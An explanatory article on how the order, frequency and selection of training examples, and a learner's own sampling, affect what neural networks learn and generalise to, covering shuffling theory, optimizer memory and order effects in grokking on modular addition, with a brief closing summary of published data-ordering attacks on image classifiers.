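# How the order and selection of training data, and an agent's own behaviour, shape what learned systems generalise to

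## What do order, frequency, selection and self-sampling mean?

A machine-learning system acquires its abilities from examples. An image classifier learns to name the animal in a photograph from thousands of photographs that people have labelled, and a language model learns to continue a text from an enormous body of writing. What a system learns depends heavily on its design and on the content of the examples. It also depends on which examples the training procedure uses, how many times each appears, and in what order. Some systems partly determine which examples they get. A robot can train only on what its camera has pointed at, and a language model that trains on its own answers gets only the answers it tends to give.

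Engineers care about how training data is supplied because a better arrangement of the same data might bring a system to the same ability with less computing. The arrangement may also affect what the system does on unfamiliar cases, even when its performance on familiar ones stays the same. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, point out that researchers use separate names (selection, pruning, reweighting, mixture optimisation, curricula) for methods with a shared structure, which makes their results hard to compare.

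### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called *weights*. A network that classifies photographs of cows and camels uses its weights to compute a probability for each animal from the pixels. Before training, the weights are random, so the network's answers are no better than guesses.

Training repeats a short cycle, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression Implementation from Scratch*, a chapter of an online textbook, fits into about a dozen lines of code. The program computes predictions for some examples. It measures how wrong they are with the *loss*, a single number that is small when predictions match labels. It then works out the *gradient*: for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Finally it moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction. In symbols,

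w ← w − η · ∇L(w)

where w stands for all the weights, ∇L(w) for the gradient of the loss at their current values, and η for the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent.

In the textbook's example, a straight-line model with conveniently scaled inputs, each step multiplies the remaining error in the weights by roughly 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.003 the error shrinks by 0.3% per step, and with η = 0.3 it shrinks by 30%. With η = 3 the factor is −2, so every step overshoots the target and lands twice as far away on the other side. No such simple formula holds for networks with many layers, but training still takes too long if the steps are too small and fails if they are too large.

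Computing the gradient over the whole training set for every step would be very slow, so programs compute it on a *batch*, a small group of examples, and update the weights after each batch. An *epoch* is one pass through the whole training set. With 1,000 photographs and batches of 32, an epoch consists of 32 updates, the last on the remaining 8 photographs.

### Why the examples come shuffled

The gradient of a batch is an estimate of the gradient of the whole set. If the program picks the batch at random, the estimate is unbiased, or right on average, and its expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/b, where b is the number of examples in the batch. If the program takes examples in the order they were filed, neither property is guaranteed. *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a textbook chapter by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), gives the example of a list of blood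 tests arranged by patient, with five samples from one person, then three from the next. A batch of consecutive rows would represent one patient rather than the population. A folder of photographs sorted by species has the same problem. If 500 of the 1,000 pictures are cows and they come first, the first fifteen batches contain no camels, and "cow" is the correct answer for every picture in them.

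Proofs that gradient descent converges rely on this lack of bias. They treat each batch gradient as the true gradient plus noise that averages to zero. With a constant learning rate, the weights approach their best values and then fluctuate around them because of this noise. For small steps, the variance of the fluctuations is proportional to η/b. *Learning-rate decay*, which means shrinking η during training, reduces the fluctuations. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* gives the classic conditions for convergence, which Robbins and Monro established in 1951 for a well-behaved class of loss functions. The learning rates must add up to infinity, so that the weights can move as far as they need to, and the squares of the learning rates must have a finite sum, so that the total noise stays bounded.

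The classic proofs assume that every draw is independent, as if someone picked a photograph, put it back and picked again. Real training programs instead shuffle the whole set at the start of each epoch and go through it in that order, so every example appears exactly once per pass. This is what *random shuffling* usually means. It often works better than independent draws, but it is harder to analyse, because the examples already used determine which ones are left. *Why Random Reshuffling Beats Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2015) identifies these dependencies as the obstacle to a theory of why shuffling does so well.

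The theory has since caught up for one class of problems. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compares upper limits on how far the loss can still be, on average, from its lowest value after K epochs over n examples. Leaving out constant factors, the limits are

independent draws: D²/(ηnK) + ησ²

a fresh shuffle each epoch: D²/(ηnK) + min{1, ηnL} · ησ²

D is the distance between the starting weights and the best ones. It is fixed, so the fraction that appears in both limits shrinks as training goes on. σ² measures how much the gradients for individual examples differ at the best weights, and L limits how abruptly the gradient can change. Since min{1, ηnL} is never more than 1, the limit for shuffling is never worse than the other, and it is strictly better for small learning rates. Earlier results held only for learning rates below about 1/(nL), which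 is tiny when n is in the millions. Liu's proof covers smooth, convex losses, which are shaped like a single bowl. Neural network losses are not convex, so the theorem is encouraging for them but does not guarantee the same result.

Reshuffling billions of examples each time is not always practical. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville report that shuffling once and storing the result is usually enough, but that never shuffling can seriously harm training.

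### Many passes or one

How much an example's position in the training sequence can matter depends on how often the example is repeated. Dive into Deep Learning cites a typical recipe for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which trains on 1.28 million images for 90 epochs in batches of 256, or about 450,000 updates. Each image appears 90 times, spread across the run.

Language models, by contrast, typically make only one pass over their data during *pretraining*, the long first phase of training on broad text, because new text has been abundant and repeating old text is inefficient. Elgaar and Amiri (2026) point out in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* that when each piece of text appears once, its place in the sequence determines the only stage of training it can directly influence.

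One pass also has a statistical advantage. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville explain that a batch of examples the network has never trained on gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the whole population the examples came from, including cases nobody collected. From the second epoch onwards, the estimate is biased because training reuses examples. Extra passes usually help anyway, because they reduce training error by more than they widen the gap between error on training examples and error on new ones.

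However, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, observe that pretraining increasingly repeats data instead of making a single pass over it, because the stock of public human-written text grows more slowly than the amount larger models need. They write the length of a run as D = R × U, where U is the number of distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) and R is the number of epochs. A strict single pass has R = 1, and the ImageNet recipe has R = 90.

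### Four ways to change the supply

The cow-and-camel classifier comes from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019). Most photographs of cows are taken in green pastures and most of camels in deserts, so the background usually indicates the animal. Suppose the collection has 500 photographs of cows, 450 on grass and 50 on beaches, and 500 of camels, 450 on sand and 50 in green fields. Training lasts ten epochs, so the network gets 10,000 views, ten of each photograph.

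**Order** is the sequence in which the network sees the 10,000 views. It can change while each photograph still comes up ten times, for instance if all the cow views move to the first half and all the camel views to the second. A network trained this way may get worse at recognising cows during the second half. Losing earlier abilities through later training is called *forgetting*, and the standard remedy is *replay*, which mixes some of the earlier data back into the later training. A *curriculum* is a planned order, usually from easy examples to hard ones.

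**Frequency** is how often each photograph is shown, which can vary even if none are removed. If each of the 100 pictures with an unusual background is shown 50 times, they take up 5,000 of the views, and the other 900 get between five and six views each. The order can still be random.

**Selection** means leaving some photographs out. Someone might delete those 100 unusual pictures as unrepresentative. If the run still lasts 10,000 views, each of the remaining 900 appears about eleven times instead of ten. When the number of views is fixed, selection therefore nearly always changes frequency too.

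**Self-sampling** means that a learner's current state affects which examples it trains on next. An example is a drone that trains on photographs it takes itself, rather than on a fixed folder. If its weights associate cows with green, and it searches for cows where its model predicts they will be, it will fly over pastures and collect more photographs of cows on grass. It may never photograph the cows on beaches. Training on the new photographs then changes the weights, which affect where the drone flies next, a feedback loop that a fixed folder cannot produce.

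Xu and colleagues supply a notation that covers order, frequency, selection and self-sampling. At step t of training, the procedure draws example i from a pool of available examples with probability q(t, i). Selection sets q to zero for some examples and keeps it equal for the rest. Unequal values change how often examples appear, which Xu and colleagues call reweighting. In self-sampling, the pool changes as the model generates new material. Values of q that change with t impose an order, but they change only the order when the sum of q(t, i) over all steps stays the same for every example. Published curricula often don't meet this condition. Xu and colleagues call any planned change of exposure over time a curriculum, whether or not the totals stay equal, so a curriculum may succeed because it changes frequency.

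Some researchers separate order from selection. Elgaar and Amiri fix the set of text samples and vary only their order, and *Data Efficacy for Language Model Training* (2025) treats selection and ordering as separate stages, with selection optional. But order can't be fully separated from frequency in the short run. Halfway through the sorted cow-and-camel sequence, every recent batch has contained only cows, even though the full sequence has equal numbers of cows and camels.

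The terms for self-sampling come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) calls such a learner an agent and defines its *policy* as the rule for choosing an action in its current state. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models, treating the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. *On-policy* data come from the learner's current policy. *Off-policy* data come from any other source, such as human demonstrations, another model's answers, or the learner's own output from before its latest updates. The drone's photographs from this morning's flight are on-policy until its next update. Its photographs from last month are already off-policy, because its policy has been updated since it took them.

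### Three things that "better" can mean

Suppose someone changes the supply in one of these ways and reports that the classifier got better. The network may have learned faster, reaching 90% accuracy after 150 updates instead of 300, but levelled off at the same accuracy as it would have otherwise. Or it may have reached a higher final accuracy, making fewer mistakes on new photographs after training. Faster training is useful, but it isn't evidence that the finished network is any different. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, likewise treat speed of convergence and performance on new cases as separate effects of data order.

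A change in supply can also alter the rule the network learns without changing either figure. With the 100 unusual photographs removed, a network that recognises the animal's shape labels all 900 remaining pictures correctly, but so does one that uses the shortcut Arjovsky and colleagues describe, answering "cow" for green backgrounds and "camel" for beige ones. The training loss can't be used to tell them apart. Restoring the unusual pictures gives only limited help, because the colour rule still labels 900 of the 1,000 correctly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) makes the same point about the original thought experiment, where background colour is a very easy signal to use and relying on it barely increases the loss.

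The two rules differ in how they generalise, meaning what they do on cases outside the training set. *Generalisation within the training distribution* concerns new photographs from the same sort of source, with similar framing and locations. If that source is the tidied collection, the shape and colour rules both classify every photograph correctly. *Generalisation beyond the training distribution* concerns photographs from other sources, where the colour rule misclassifies a cow on a beach as a camel. Experimenters usually test a classifier on part of the collection that they set aside before training, which measures only generalisation within the distribution. To find out which rule the network has learned, they have to test it on pictures where the rules disagree, such as cows on sand and camels on grass.

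## Why does the order of examples change the weights at all?

Order matters because the program computes each gradient at the weights that earlier batches have produced, so an early batch changes the size and direction of every later step. For example, a batch of camels has a different gradient after fifteen batches of cows than it has at the start of training. If every batch moved the weights by a fixed amount, order would not matter, because the changes would add up to the same total in any order.

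### Two steps in either order

Suppose two batches, A and B, have losses L_A and L_B, which depend on the weights θ. The gradients of these losses at the starting point are g_A and g_B. Their *Hessians*, H_A and H_B, are the tables of second derivatives that describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. With a single weight, the Hessian is one number, the curvature of the loss.

A step on A moves the weights to θ − ηg_A. The gradient of B at this new point is approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A, which is its old value plus a correction for the distance moved. Up to errors of order η³, the end points are

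A then B: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

B then A: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

The parts in η are identical, so the whole difference sits in η²:

θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The expression in parentheses is called the *bracket term*, after the Lie bracket, which is used in geometry to measure how much the result of two motions depends on their order. It compares how much a step on A changes the gradient of B with how much a step on B changes the gradient of A. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves the formula for smooth losses and small enough learning rates. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) reports gaps of 0.99 to 1.00 times the predicted size on small image classifiers, at learning rates up to 0.01.

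The effect appears even with a single weight, θ. Let L_A = ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1, and L_B = ½·4(θ + 1)², which is lowest at θ = −1 and four times as curved. Training starts at θ = 0 with learning rate η = 0.1. The gradients there are −1 for A and 4 for B.

- A then B: the step on A moves θ to 0.1. The gradient of B has now grown to 4.4, so the second step ends at 0.1 − 0.44 = −0.34.
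- B then A: the step on B moves θ to −0.4. The gradient of A is now −1.4, so the second step ends at −0.4 + 0.14 = −0.26.

The gap is −0.08. The formula gives exactly this value, 0.01 × (4 × (−1) − 1 × 4) = −0.08, because the higher-order terms it omits are zero for quadratic losses.

For any two one-weight quadratics, the bracket term is the product of the curvatures times the signed distance from A's minimum to B's, here 1 × 4 × (−2) = −8. So order matters when both batches constrain the same weight and pull it towards different values. With many weights, order can matter even if the two losses share a minimum, because the bracket term can be nonzero elsewhere if the product of their curvature matrices depends on the order of multiplication. *Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) describes the opposite case, where the paths of steepest descent on two bodies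 of data commute everywhere. Then only the amount of each matters, and one could train on all of the first and then all of the second without a worse result.

Batches drawn from the same source tend to have similar gradients, which makes the bracket term small. Dherin (2023) makes this argument in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis* and expects the term to be large where the data change abruptly, as they do halfway through the sorted cow-and-camel sequence.

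### What shuffling cancels and what it leaves

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the bracket term. Random shuffling makes the two orders equally likely, so the term averages to zero. The same holds for a whole epoch, since every sequence of batches is as likely as its reverse. A single run still follows one particular order and is displaced by it. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that running one epoch and then repeating its batches in reverse removes even this displacement, to order η².

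The average over orders does not equal ordinary descent on the training loss, however. Smith and colleagues identified what remains by *backward error analysis*, a technique from numerical mathematics. It looks for an altered loss such that a perfectly smooth descent on it would pass through the points that finite steps actually reach. For an epoch of m batches, that altered loss is

C(θ) + (η/4m) · Σ ‖∇C_k(θ)‖²

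where C is the average loss, C_k the loss on batch k, and the sum runs over all batches. The second part is an *implicit regulariser*: it steers training towards some solutions, though nobody wrote it into the program. It is large where the overall slope is steep and where the batches disagree about which way to go, so training drifts away from such places. In the one-weight example the average loss is lowest at −0.6. With η = 0.1 and a fresh shuffle each epoch, the weight at the end of an epoch averages −0.652, and the altered loss has its minimum at −0.641.

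This bias can affect final accuracy as well as speed. Smith and colleagues added the regulariser to the loss explicitly and found that this raised test accuracy when the learning rate was small. But their derivation assumes that the learning rate η times the number of batches per epoch is small. The ImageNet recipe has 5,000 batches per epoch, so even a learning rate of 0.001 gives a product of 5, and the terms they neglect may matter.

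*On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) drops the assumption of small curvature, though it still requires that the weights move only a short way during the period studied. Under that condition, a shuffled epoch is equivalent, on average, to the same number of steps on independently drawn examples plus one extra step on a regulariser. The extra step acts mostly along flat directions, in which the loss hardly changes, and moves the weights to where gradients vary less between examples. Independent draws produce no such drift, so the weights cross flat regions only through accumulated noise, which takes longer. The two methods may still reach the same minimum.

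### When order stops mattering

If the one-weight example is trained for many epochs with η fixed at 0.1, the weight at the end of each epoch settles at −0.739 when A always comes before B, and at −0.565 when B always comes first. With η = 0.01 the two values are −0.613 and −0.597, and both approach −0.6 as η shrinks towards zero. So when a convex loss has a single minimum, the final weights don't depend on the history of training, provided the learning rate decays towards zero slowly enough for the weights to reach that minimum.

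A neural network's loss has more than one minimum. A small shift in the weights early in training can send them toward a different minimum, where they settle as the learning rate decays. Researchers have tested how large this effect can be by training networks on modular arithmetic and varying only the order of the examples.

The other obstacle is the continuing influence of the latest batches, which is usually reduced by decaying the learning rate. Dherin, Avelin and colleagues (2025) found in *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning* that reversing the order of the updates has a similar effect at a constant learning rate. In ordinary training, each new batch acts on the weights that all earlier batches have produced. In their backward version, the program returns to the starting weights whenever a batch arrives and applies all the batches received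 so far, from newest to oldest.

A quadratic loss ½θ² with random noise in each gradient shows why the backward order helps. Each step multiplies the current weights by 1 − η, which also shrinks the noise left from earlier steps. In ordinary training, the newest noise always shifts the weights by η times its size, however long training has lasted, so the weights never stop moving and converge only to a probability distribution. The backward version applies the newest batch first, so the remaining steps shrink its noise by a factor of (1 − η) to the power n − 1, where n is the number of batches. With η = 0.1 and 100 batches, that factor is about 0.00003, and the weights converge to a point.

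The proof covers regions where every update brings any two sets of weights closer together, such as near a minimum where the batch losses are strongly convex. Experiments outside that setting gave results consistent with it. Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs for 2,000 steps in batches of 8. Training loss was steadier and fell faster with the backward version. The final weights are no better on average, because they amount to a random draw from the distribution of weights that ordinary training moves through. The method also needs a lot of computation, since 2,000 backward steps take about two million updates. It is useful as evidence that much of the jitter late in training comes from which batches happened to be last.

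### Optimizers with memory

Everything so far concerns plain gradient descent, in which a step depends only on the current weights and batch. Most large networks train with optimizers that also keep a running record. With *momentum*, the program maintains a moving average m of recent gradients and steps along that:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g, then θ ← θ − ηm

where β is typically 0.9. AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps the same kind of average and also scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients.

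AdamW's running average of gradients spreads each one over many steps. By the end of a stretch of training, an early gradient has acted repeatedly, while the last has acted only once, at a tenth of its strength. In *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, Sweeney (2026) calculates that across a 16-step window, the share of a gradient applied by the end falls from 0.815 for the first gradient to 0.100 for the last. The remainder stays in the average and acts on any later steps.

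Momentum multiplies each gradient by a factor that depends on the batch's position, so the effect of order is proportional to η instead of η². With β = 0.9 and an average that starts at zero, the one-weight example ends at −0.021 after A then B, and at −0.066 after B then A. The gap is 0.044, with the opposite sign to the gap under plain gradient descent, because the first batch now counts for more. Reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks the gap a hundredfold under plain gradient descent, to −0.0008, but only about tenfold under momentum, to 0.0045.

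Sweeney confirmed the two scaling laws on Pythia-1B, a small open language model. The order effect grew as the learning rate η to the power 1.99 for plain gradient descent and 1.00 with momentum. As a control, Sweeney lengthened the momentum's memory in step with every cut in the learning rate, so that positions within the window counted almost equally. The power rose back to 1.96, which supports the explanation.

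*Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) provides independent evidence from image classifiers. The researchers took networks early in training and compared their predictions after training on batch A then B with their predictions after B then A. In the cases they plotted, the difference grew as the steps per batch increased from one to six, though typically more slowly if they cleared the optimizer's memory between batches. In a related test, they gave a network two differently altered versions of the same images, followed by an identical second batch, and measured whether the second batch widened or narrowed the difference. In 14 of 50 set-ups, clearing the memory switched the effect from widening to narrowing or the reverse.

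The order of examples can make the worse of two training recipes look better. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on two mixes of mathematics and code, 50/50 and 70/30. Each mix got 25 runs of 512 AdamW steps, each with a different shuffle. The table gives the average gap between the mixes in loss on held-out text, the standard deviation due to order (the order spread), and how often a comparison based on one shuffle per mix had the wrong sign. The last column uses Sweeney's formula, 15.7 × (order spread ÷ gap)², to estimate how many runs per mix are needed to detect the gap 80% of the time at the 5% significance level.

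| Learning rate | Average gap | Spread from order | Reversed comparisons | Runs needed per mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% | about 65 |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% | about 170 |

At the highest learning rate, comparing two recipes on a single shuffle is little better than chance at identifying the better one. The gaps between these recipes are very small, though, and an unlucky shuffle would rarely hide a large advantage. Fixing the shuffle seed makes the comparison repeatable but no more reliable.

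The theory applies to short windows of training, so the effect of order over a long run depends on how the displacements from those windows add up. If the program reshuffles the data independently for each window, the displacements from N windows partly cancel, and their total grows roughly as η√N. If a planned order pushes the weights in the same direction in every window, the total can grow as ηN. A curriculum may therefore change the weights much more than one would expect from the variation between random shuffles.

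### Predicting which task should come first

The bracket term gives the direction in which the two end points differ. Multiplying it by the gradient of a target loss predicts which order will do better on that target. In the one-weight example, let the target be L_A. Its gradient at −0.3, midway between the two end points, is −1.3, and −1.3 × −8 = 10.4. The product is positive, so B then A should give the lower loss, by η² × 10.4 = 0.104. The actual losses, 0.898 for A then B and 0.794 for B then A, differ by that amount.

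For a network with a billion weights, the full Hessian would have a billion billion entries, but the calculation needs only its product with one vector, which takes about as much compute as two gradients. Sweeney tested the prediction on pairs of fine-tuning tasks in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*. After one step per task, it was correct about the better order in 98.1% of cases for instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers) and 98.9% for preference training (on pairs of better and worse answers), compared with 50% for guessing. After 20 steps per task, with the prediction still made at the start, accuracy fell to 73.1% and 72.2%. In a longer test on Llama-3.2-1B with different kinds of text, accuracy was 81.5% after 20 steps per source and 65.3% after 50.

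Those figures are for plain gradient descent, and the main tests on language models trained only 1–2% of the weights, all in the last layer. With AdamW, the prediction was right 57.1% of the time after 20 steps. This is expected, because the formula leaves out optimizer memory, which has the larger effect. A version adapted to Adam reached 59.6% after 10 steps, so there is not yet a dependable predictor for the optimizers that most language models use.

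Rukhovich and colleagues tested the idea on a small GPT-2 model that learned English and Russian from scratch. Starting from four points in training, they ran 4,000 steps with more of one language and then 4,000 with more of the other, keeping the totals equal. The model generally ended up better at the language it had seen more of last. The bracket term predicted the direction of the order effect correctly at three of the four points, but estimated its size poorly. Even this partial success wasn't guaranteed, because the run used Adam and thousands of steps are far outside the range in which the derivation holds.

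How well the bracket term predicts the effect of order also depends on how well the network has learned the first task. Kwapong trained small classifiers on one pair of categories and then another, for several hundred steps each, and compared the bracket term early in the second task with the final difference in first-task loss between the two orders. When the network had learned the first task well, the rank correlation was 0.68 to 0.83 (1 means identical rankings). When it had only half learned the task, the correlation fell to 0.03 if forgetting was slow and 0.29 if it was fast. Kwapong attributes this drop to the first task's gradient, which is close to zero once the task is learned, so that harm to the task depends mainly on curvature, which the bracket term captures. When the task is half learned, the gradient is still large, and training on the second task can raise the first task's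 loss simply by moving the weights along that gradient.

Someone who did not see the training can also use the bracket term to work out the order of the data. In Sweeney (2026), *Commutator Memory*, two copies of a language model took one plain gradient step on each of two sources, in opposite orders. Projecting the difference between their weights onto the bracket term identified which copy had followed which order in 92% of cases across four models. The method needs both copies and both sources, and the trace of the order in the weights fades as training continues.

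## Can order alone decide what a network generalises to?

Networks with different weights can still behave the same way on new cases. To test whether order alone can change that behaviour, researchers train copies of one network on the same examples, the same number of times each, and vary only the sequence. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports the most extreme result of this kind. Trained on the same 300,000 sums, a network learned modular addition almost perfectly in two orders and hardly at all in two others.

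### Four orders of the same sums

The sums were additions modulo 9973, so the count returns to zero on reaching 9973. For example, 9,000 + 2,000 gives 11,000 − 9,973 = 1,027. LeDoux trained the network on 300,000 pairs of numbers, drawn at random from about 99.5 million possible pairs (0.3%), and tested it on a million others. The network was a two-layer *transformer*, a small version of the design that language models use. It received every number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, so it had to learn the structure of arithmetic from the sums.

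The four runs had the same starting weights, settings and training pairs. They lasted up to 5,000 epochs and stopped early if test accuracy reached 99.5%.

| Order | Sequence of the training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strided | By the remainder when the first number is divided by 99, then by the first number; the same every epoch | 99.5% test accuracy at epoch 487 |
| Fixed random | One random shuffle, the same every epoch | 99.5% test accuracy at epoch 659 |
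| Fresh shuffling | A new random shuffle every epoch | Training pairs memorised; 0.30% test accuracy after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by answer | By the sum; the same every epoch | 0.02% on training pairs and 0.01% on test pairs after 5,000 epochs |

Guessing would get 0.01% of sums right, so the network trained on freshly shuffled data could do almost no sums it had not memorised. Sorting the data by answer prevented even memorisation. Each batch then contains only eight or nine different answers, all consecutive, and the next batch contains the next eight or nine. Every update therefore favours a few answers that are wrong for the batches that follow.

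The success of the fixed random order is the most surprising, because nobody designed that order and it differs from fresh shuffling only in repeating every epoch. LeDoux attributes the success to the displacements behind the bracket term, which largely cancel under fresh shuffling but add up when the order repeats.

To measure the effect of order, LeDoux ran three freshly shuffled epochs from the same weights at various points in training. The average gradient of those epochs gives the direction that does not depend on order, and the part of the real epoch's gradient outside that direction counts as the effect of order. This part made up 83–89% of the gradient's squared length in all four runs, so its size can't explain why two orders worked and two failed. The runs differed in whether the effect kept a consistent direction from epoch to epoch and whether that direction helped with the task.

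However, the measurement doesn't show which mechanism produced the effect. LeDoux trained with AdamW, and Sweeney showed that this optimizer's memory makes order matter even without any change in the gradients.

### How a stride of 99 becomes a frequency of 101

A network can do addition modulo 9973 by placing the numbers on a circle. The number n sits n × F/9973 turns around it, where F is a whole number called the *frequency*. With F = 1, the circle is like a clock face with 9973 marks. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. Totals of 9973 or more wrap around automatically, because 9973 corresponds to F complete turns, which lead back to the starting point.

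Any frequency from 1 to 4,986 gives a different usable circle. The points on each circle lie only 0.036° apart, so neighbouring answers are hard to tell apart using one circle. A network can combine several, because a wrong answer that lies close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. Researchers call this a *Fourier solution*, after Fourier analysis, which breaks patterns into regular waves.

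In the strided run, 101 was the strongest frequency in the network's representation of the numbers by epoch 3. LeDoux drew the training pairs at random, so the preference for 101 comes from their order. The first numbers of the pairs run 0, 99, 198 and so on. At frequency 101, a step of 99 covers 99 × 101/9973 = 1.003 turns of the circle, almost exactly one full turn, so consecutive numbers in training land less than 1° apart. In general, the frequency is 9973 divided by the stride, rounded to a whole number. LeDoux checked this rule in short runs with strides of 50 and 150, and the predicted frequencies of 199 and 66 appeared.

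The network then added frequencies by doubling: 202 became prominent at epoch 21, 404 at epoch 39 and 808 at epoch 61. Each doubling also doubles the angle between numbers 99 apart. That angle is under 1° at frequency 101 and about 60° after six doublings, so the network could distinguish those numbers more reliably with each doubling. In the fixed random run, the strongest early frequency was 2205, which is unrelated to 99. LeDoux's explanation is that any fixed sequence contains some accidental periodic pattern, and that modular addition can use almost any such pattern.

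The link between stride and frequency is the best-supported part of the study. LeDoux repeated the strided run with six *seeds*, the numbers that set a run's random choices. Each seed changed the starting weights and the training pairs, yet 101 was the strongest frequency every time. Frequencies are usually less stable. *Grokking on modular addition*, a set of notes on published training runs, describes two runs with identical settings, seed and data that ended with different sets of frequencies. It attributes this to rounding differences on the graphics processor. Because the strongest frequency stayed the same across seeds and changed with the stride, the result is strong evidence that order can determine which solution a network learns.

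### Would fresh shuffling have worked in the end?

The evidence that order determines whether the network generalises at all is weaker, because LeDoux ran fresh shuffling at this modulus with only one seed. All six runs with a fixed random order and five of the six with a strided order succeeded within 700 epochs. The other strided run stalled at 20–25% accuracy. Including the shuffled run, two of the thirteen runs failed. If order made no difference, the chance that the shuffled run would be one of those two is 2 in 13, or about 15%. The size of the gap is better evidence than this count, because the shuffled network was still at 0.30% accuracy after seven times as many epochs.

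But LeDoux's network may have needed more training. Networks that learn tasks like this one often memorise the training examples first and generalise suddenly much later, which researchers call *grokking*. The delay grows as data become scarcer. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports grokking in modular arithmetic with 33%, 31% and 30% of the possible examples, and longer delays with the smaller sets. With 0.3%, generalisation could take far longer than 5,000 epochs, or might never happen. Continuing LeDoux's run would not show which, because its learning rate had fallen almost to zero by the end. Someone would have to repeat the run with a learning rate that falls more slowly.

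LeDoux also appeals to theory. The best proven guarantee for networks that learn this task requires about 4.6 million examples at this modulus, ignoring constant factors, which is fifteen times as many as LeDoux used. But the guarantee only establishes that this many examples are enough, and doesn't rule out success with fewer.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, could also matter. LeDoux used a value of 0.1 for all four orders, and in the shuffled run the overall size of the number representations fell about a hundredfold. In Ootani's *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a transformer with about 12,000 weights, trained on addition modulo 10, generalised in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% with a value of 0.1 and in none with a value of 1.0. The best value for LeDoux's much larger network is unknown, and it may differ between fixed and fresh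 orders.

Ootani's study also shows the risk of drawing conclusions from few runs. Three dramatic findings from its early experiments disappeared once Ootani used many seeds. In one, changing the number of processor threads seemed to cut the success rate from 95% to 55%. The number of threads affects only the sequence in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. Over 300 seeds, the network generalised 74 times with one thread and 81 times with four, a difference well within chance, although changing the number of threads switched the outcome for 49 of the seeds.

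Ootani used the same data order within each of these pairs, so the result doesn't contradict LeDoux. But it shows that a single run near the threshold of generalisation can succeed or fail for trivial reasons. A convincing comparison of fixed and fresh orders would report success rates over many seeds and several values of weight decay. LeDoux has published the code, and the main runs take less than 36 hours on one graphics processor, but there is no known independent replication.

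A replication could also separate the sequence of the batches from the grouping of examples into batches. LeDoux treats both as part of order, and a fixed order repeats both. Keeping the batches intact and shuffling only their sequence each epoch would show how much each contributes.

### Less effect with more data

LeDoux ran the same comparison modulo 97, where 2,500 training pairs cover 26.5% of the possibilities. The strided, fixed random and freshly shuffled orders were each run with five seeds, and all the runs generalised. At a weight decay of 0.1, both fixed orders took 230 epochs on average, about 9% fewer than the 253 for fresh shuffling. At 0.01, training was slower for all three, but fixing the order helped more. The fixed random order took 1,206 epochs and the strided order 1,375, which were 32% and 23% fewer than the 1,776 for fresh shuffling. When there are enough examples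 to learn the rule, a fixed order speeds up learning but doesn't decide whether the network generalises.

LeDoux goes further and argues that shuffling causes the entire delay in grokking on the sparse task. The strided run also had a delay, though a much shorter one. Its training accuracy reached 90% at about epoch 140, while its test accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 200. LeDoux interprets this gap as a period in which the network had the right kind of solution but too few frequencies, since frequency 101 was already prominent long before.

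LeDoux acknowledges that shuffling can't be the general cause of grokking, because grokking also occurs when every update uses the whole training set and there is no order to vary. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) tests a different explanation, that the delay is the time a network needs to form representations with the structure of the task. Howe builds different kinds of structure into a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. The two explanations are compatible, since a strided order might shorten the delay by giving the network a suitable frequency within a few epochs.

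### Orders chosen to do harm

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that order can reduce accuracy even when data are plentiful. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs and changed only the order of the batches, not their contents. Test accuracy fell from 90.5% to 78.7% while training accuracy stayed above 99%, so the network generalised worse even though it still fitted its training examples. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories, a larger network's test accuracy fell from 75.6% to between 51% and 54%.

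The accuracy of a news-text classifier stayed within one percentage point of the usual 90.9% under all four batch orders. But when Shumailov and colleagues regrouped individual examples into different batches, the classifier's accuracy fell in every case, once to 56.5%, and the image classifiers ended up guessing at random. Regrouping has a stronger effect because the batches, like the all-cow batches in the sorted photographs, no longer resemble the whole training set.

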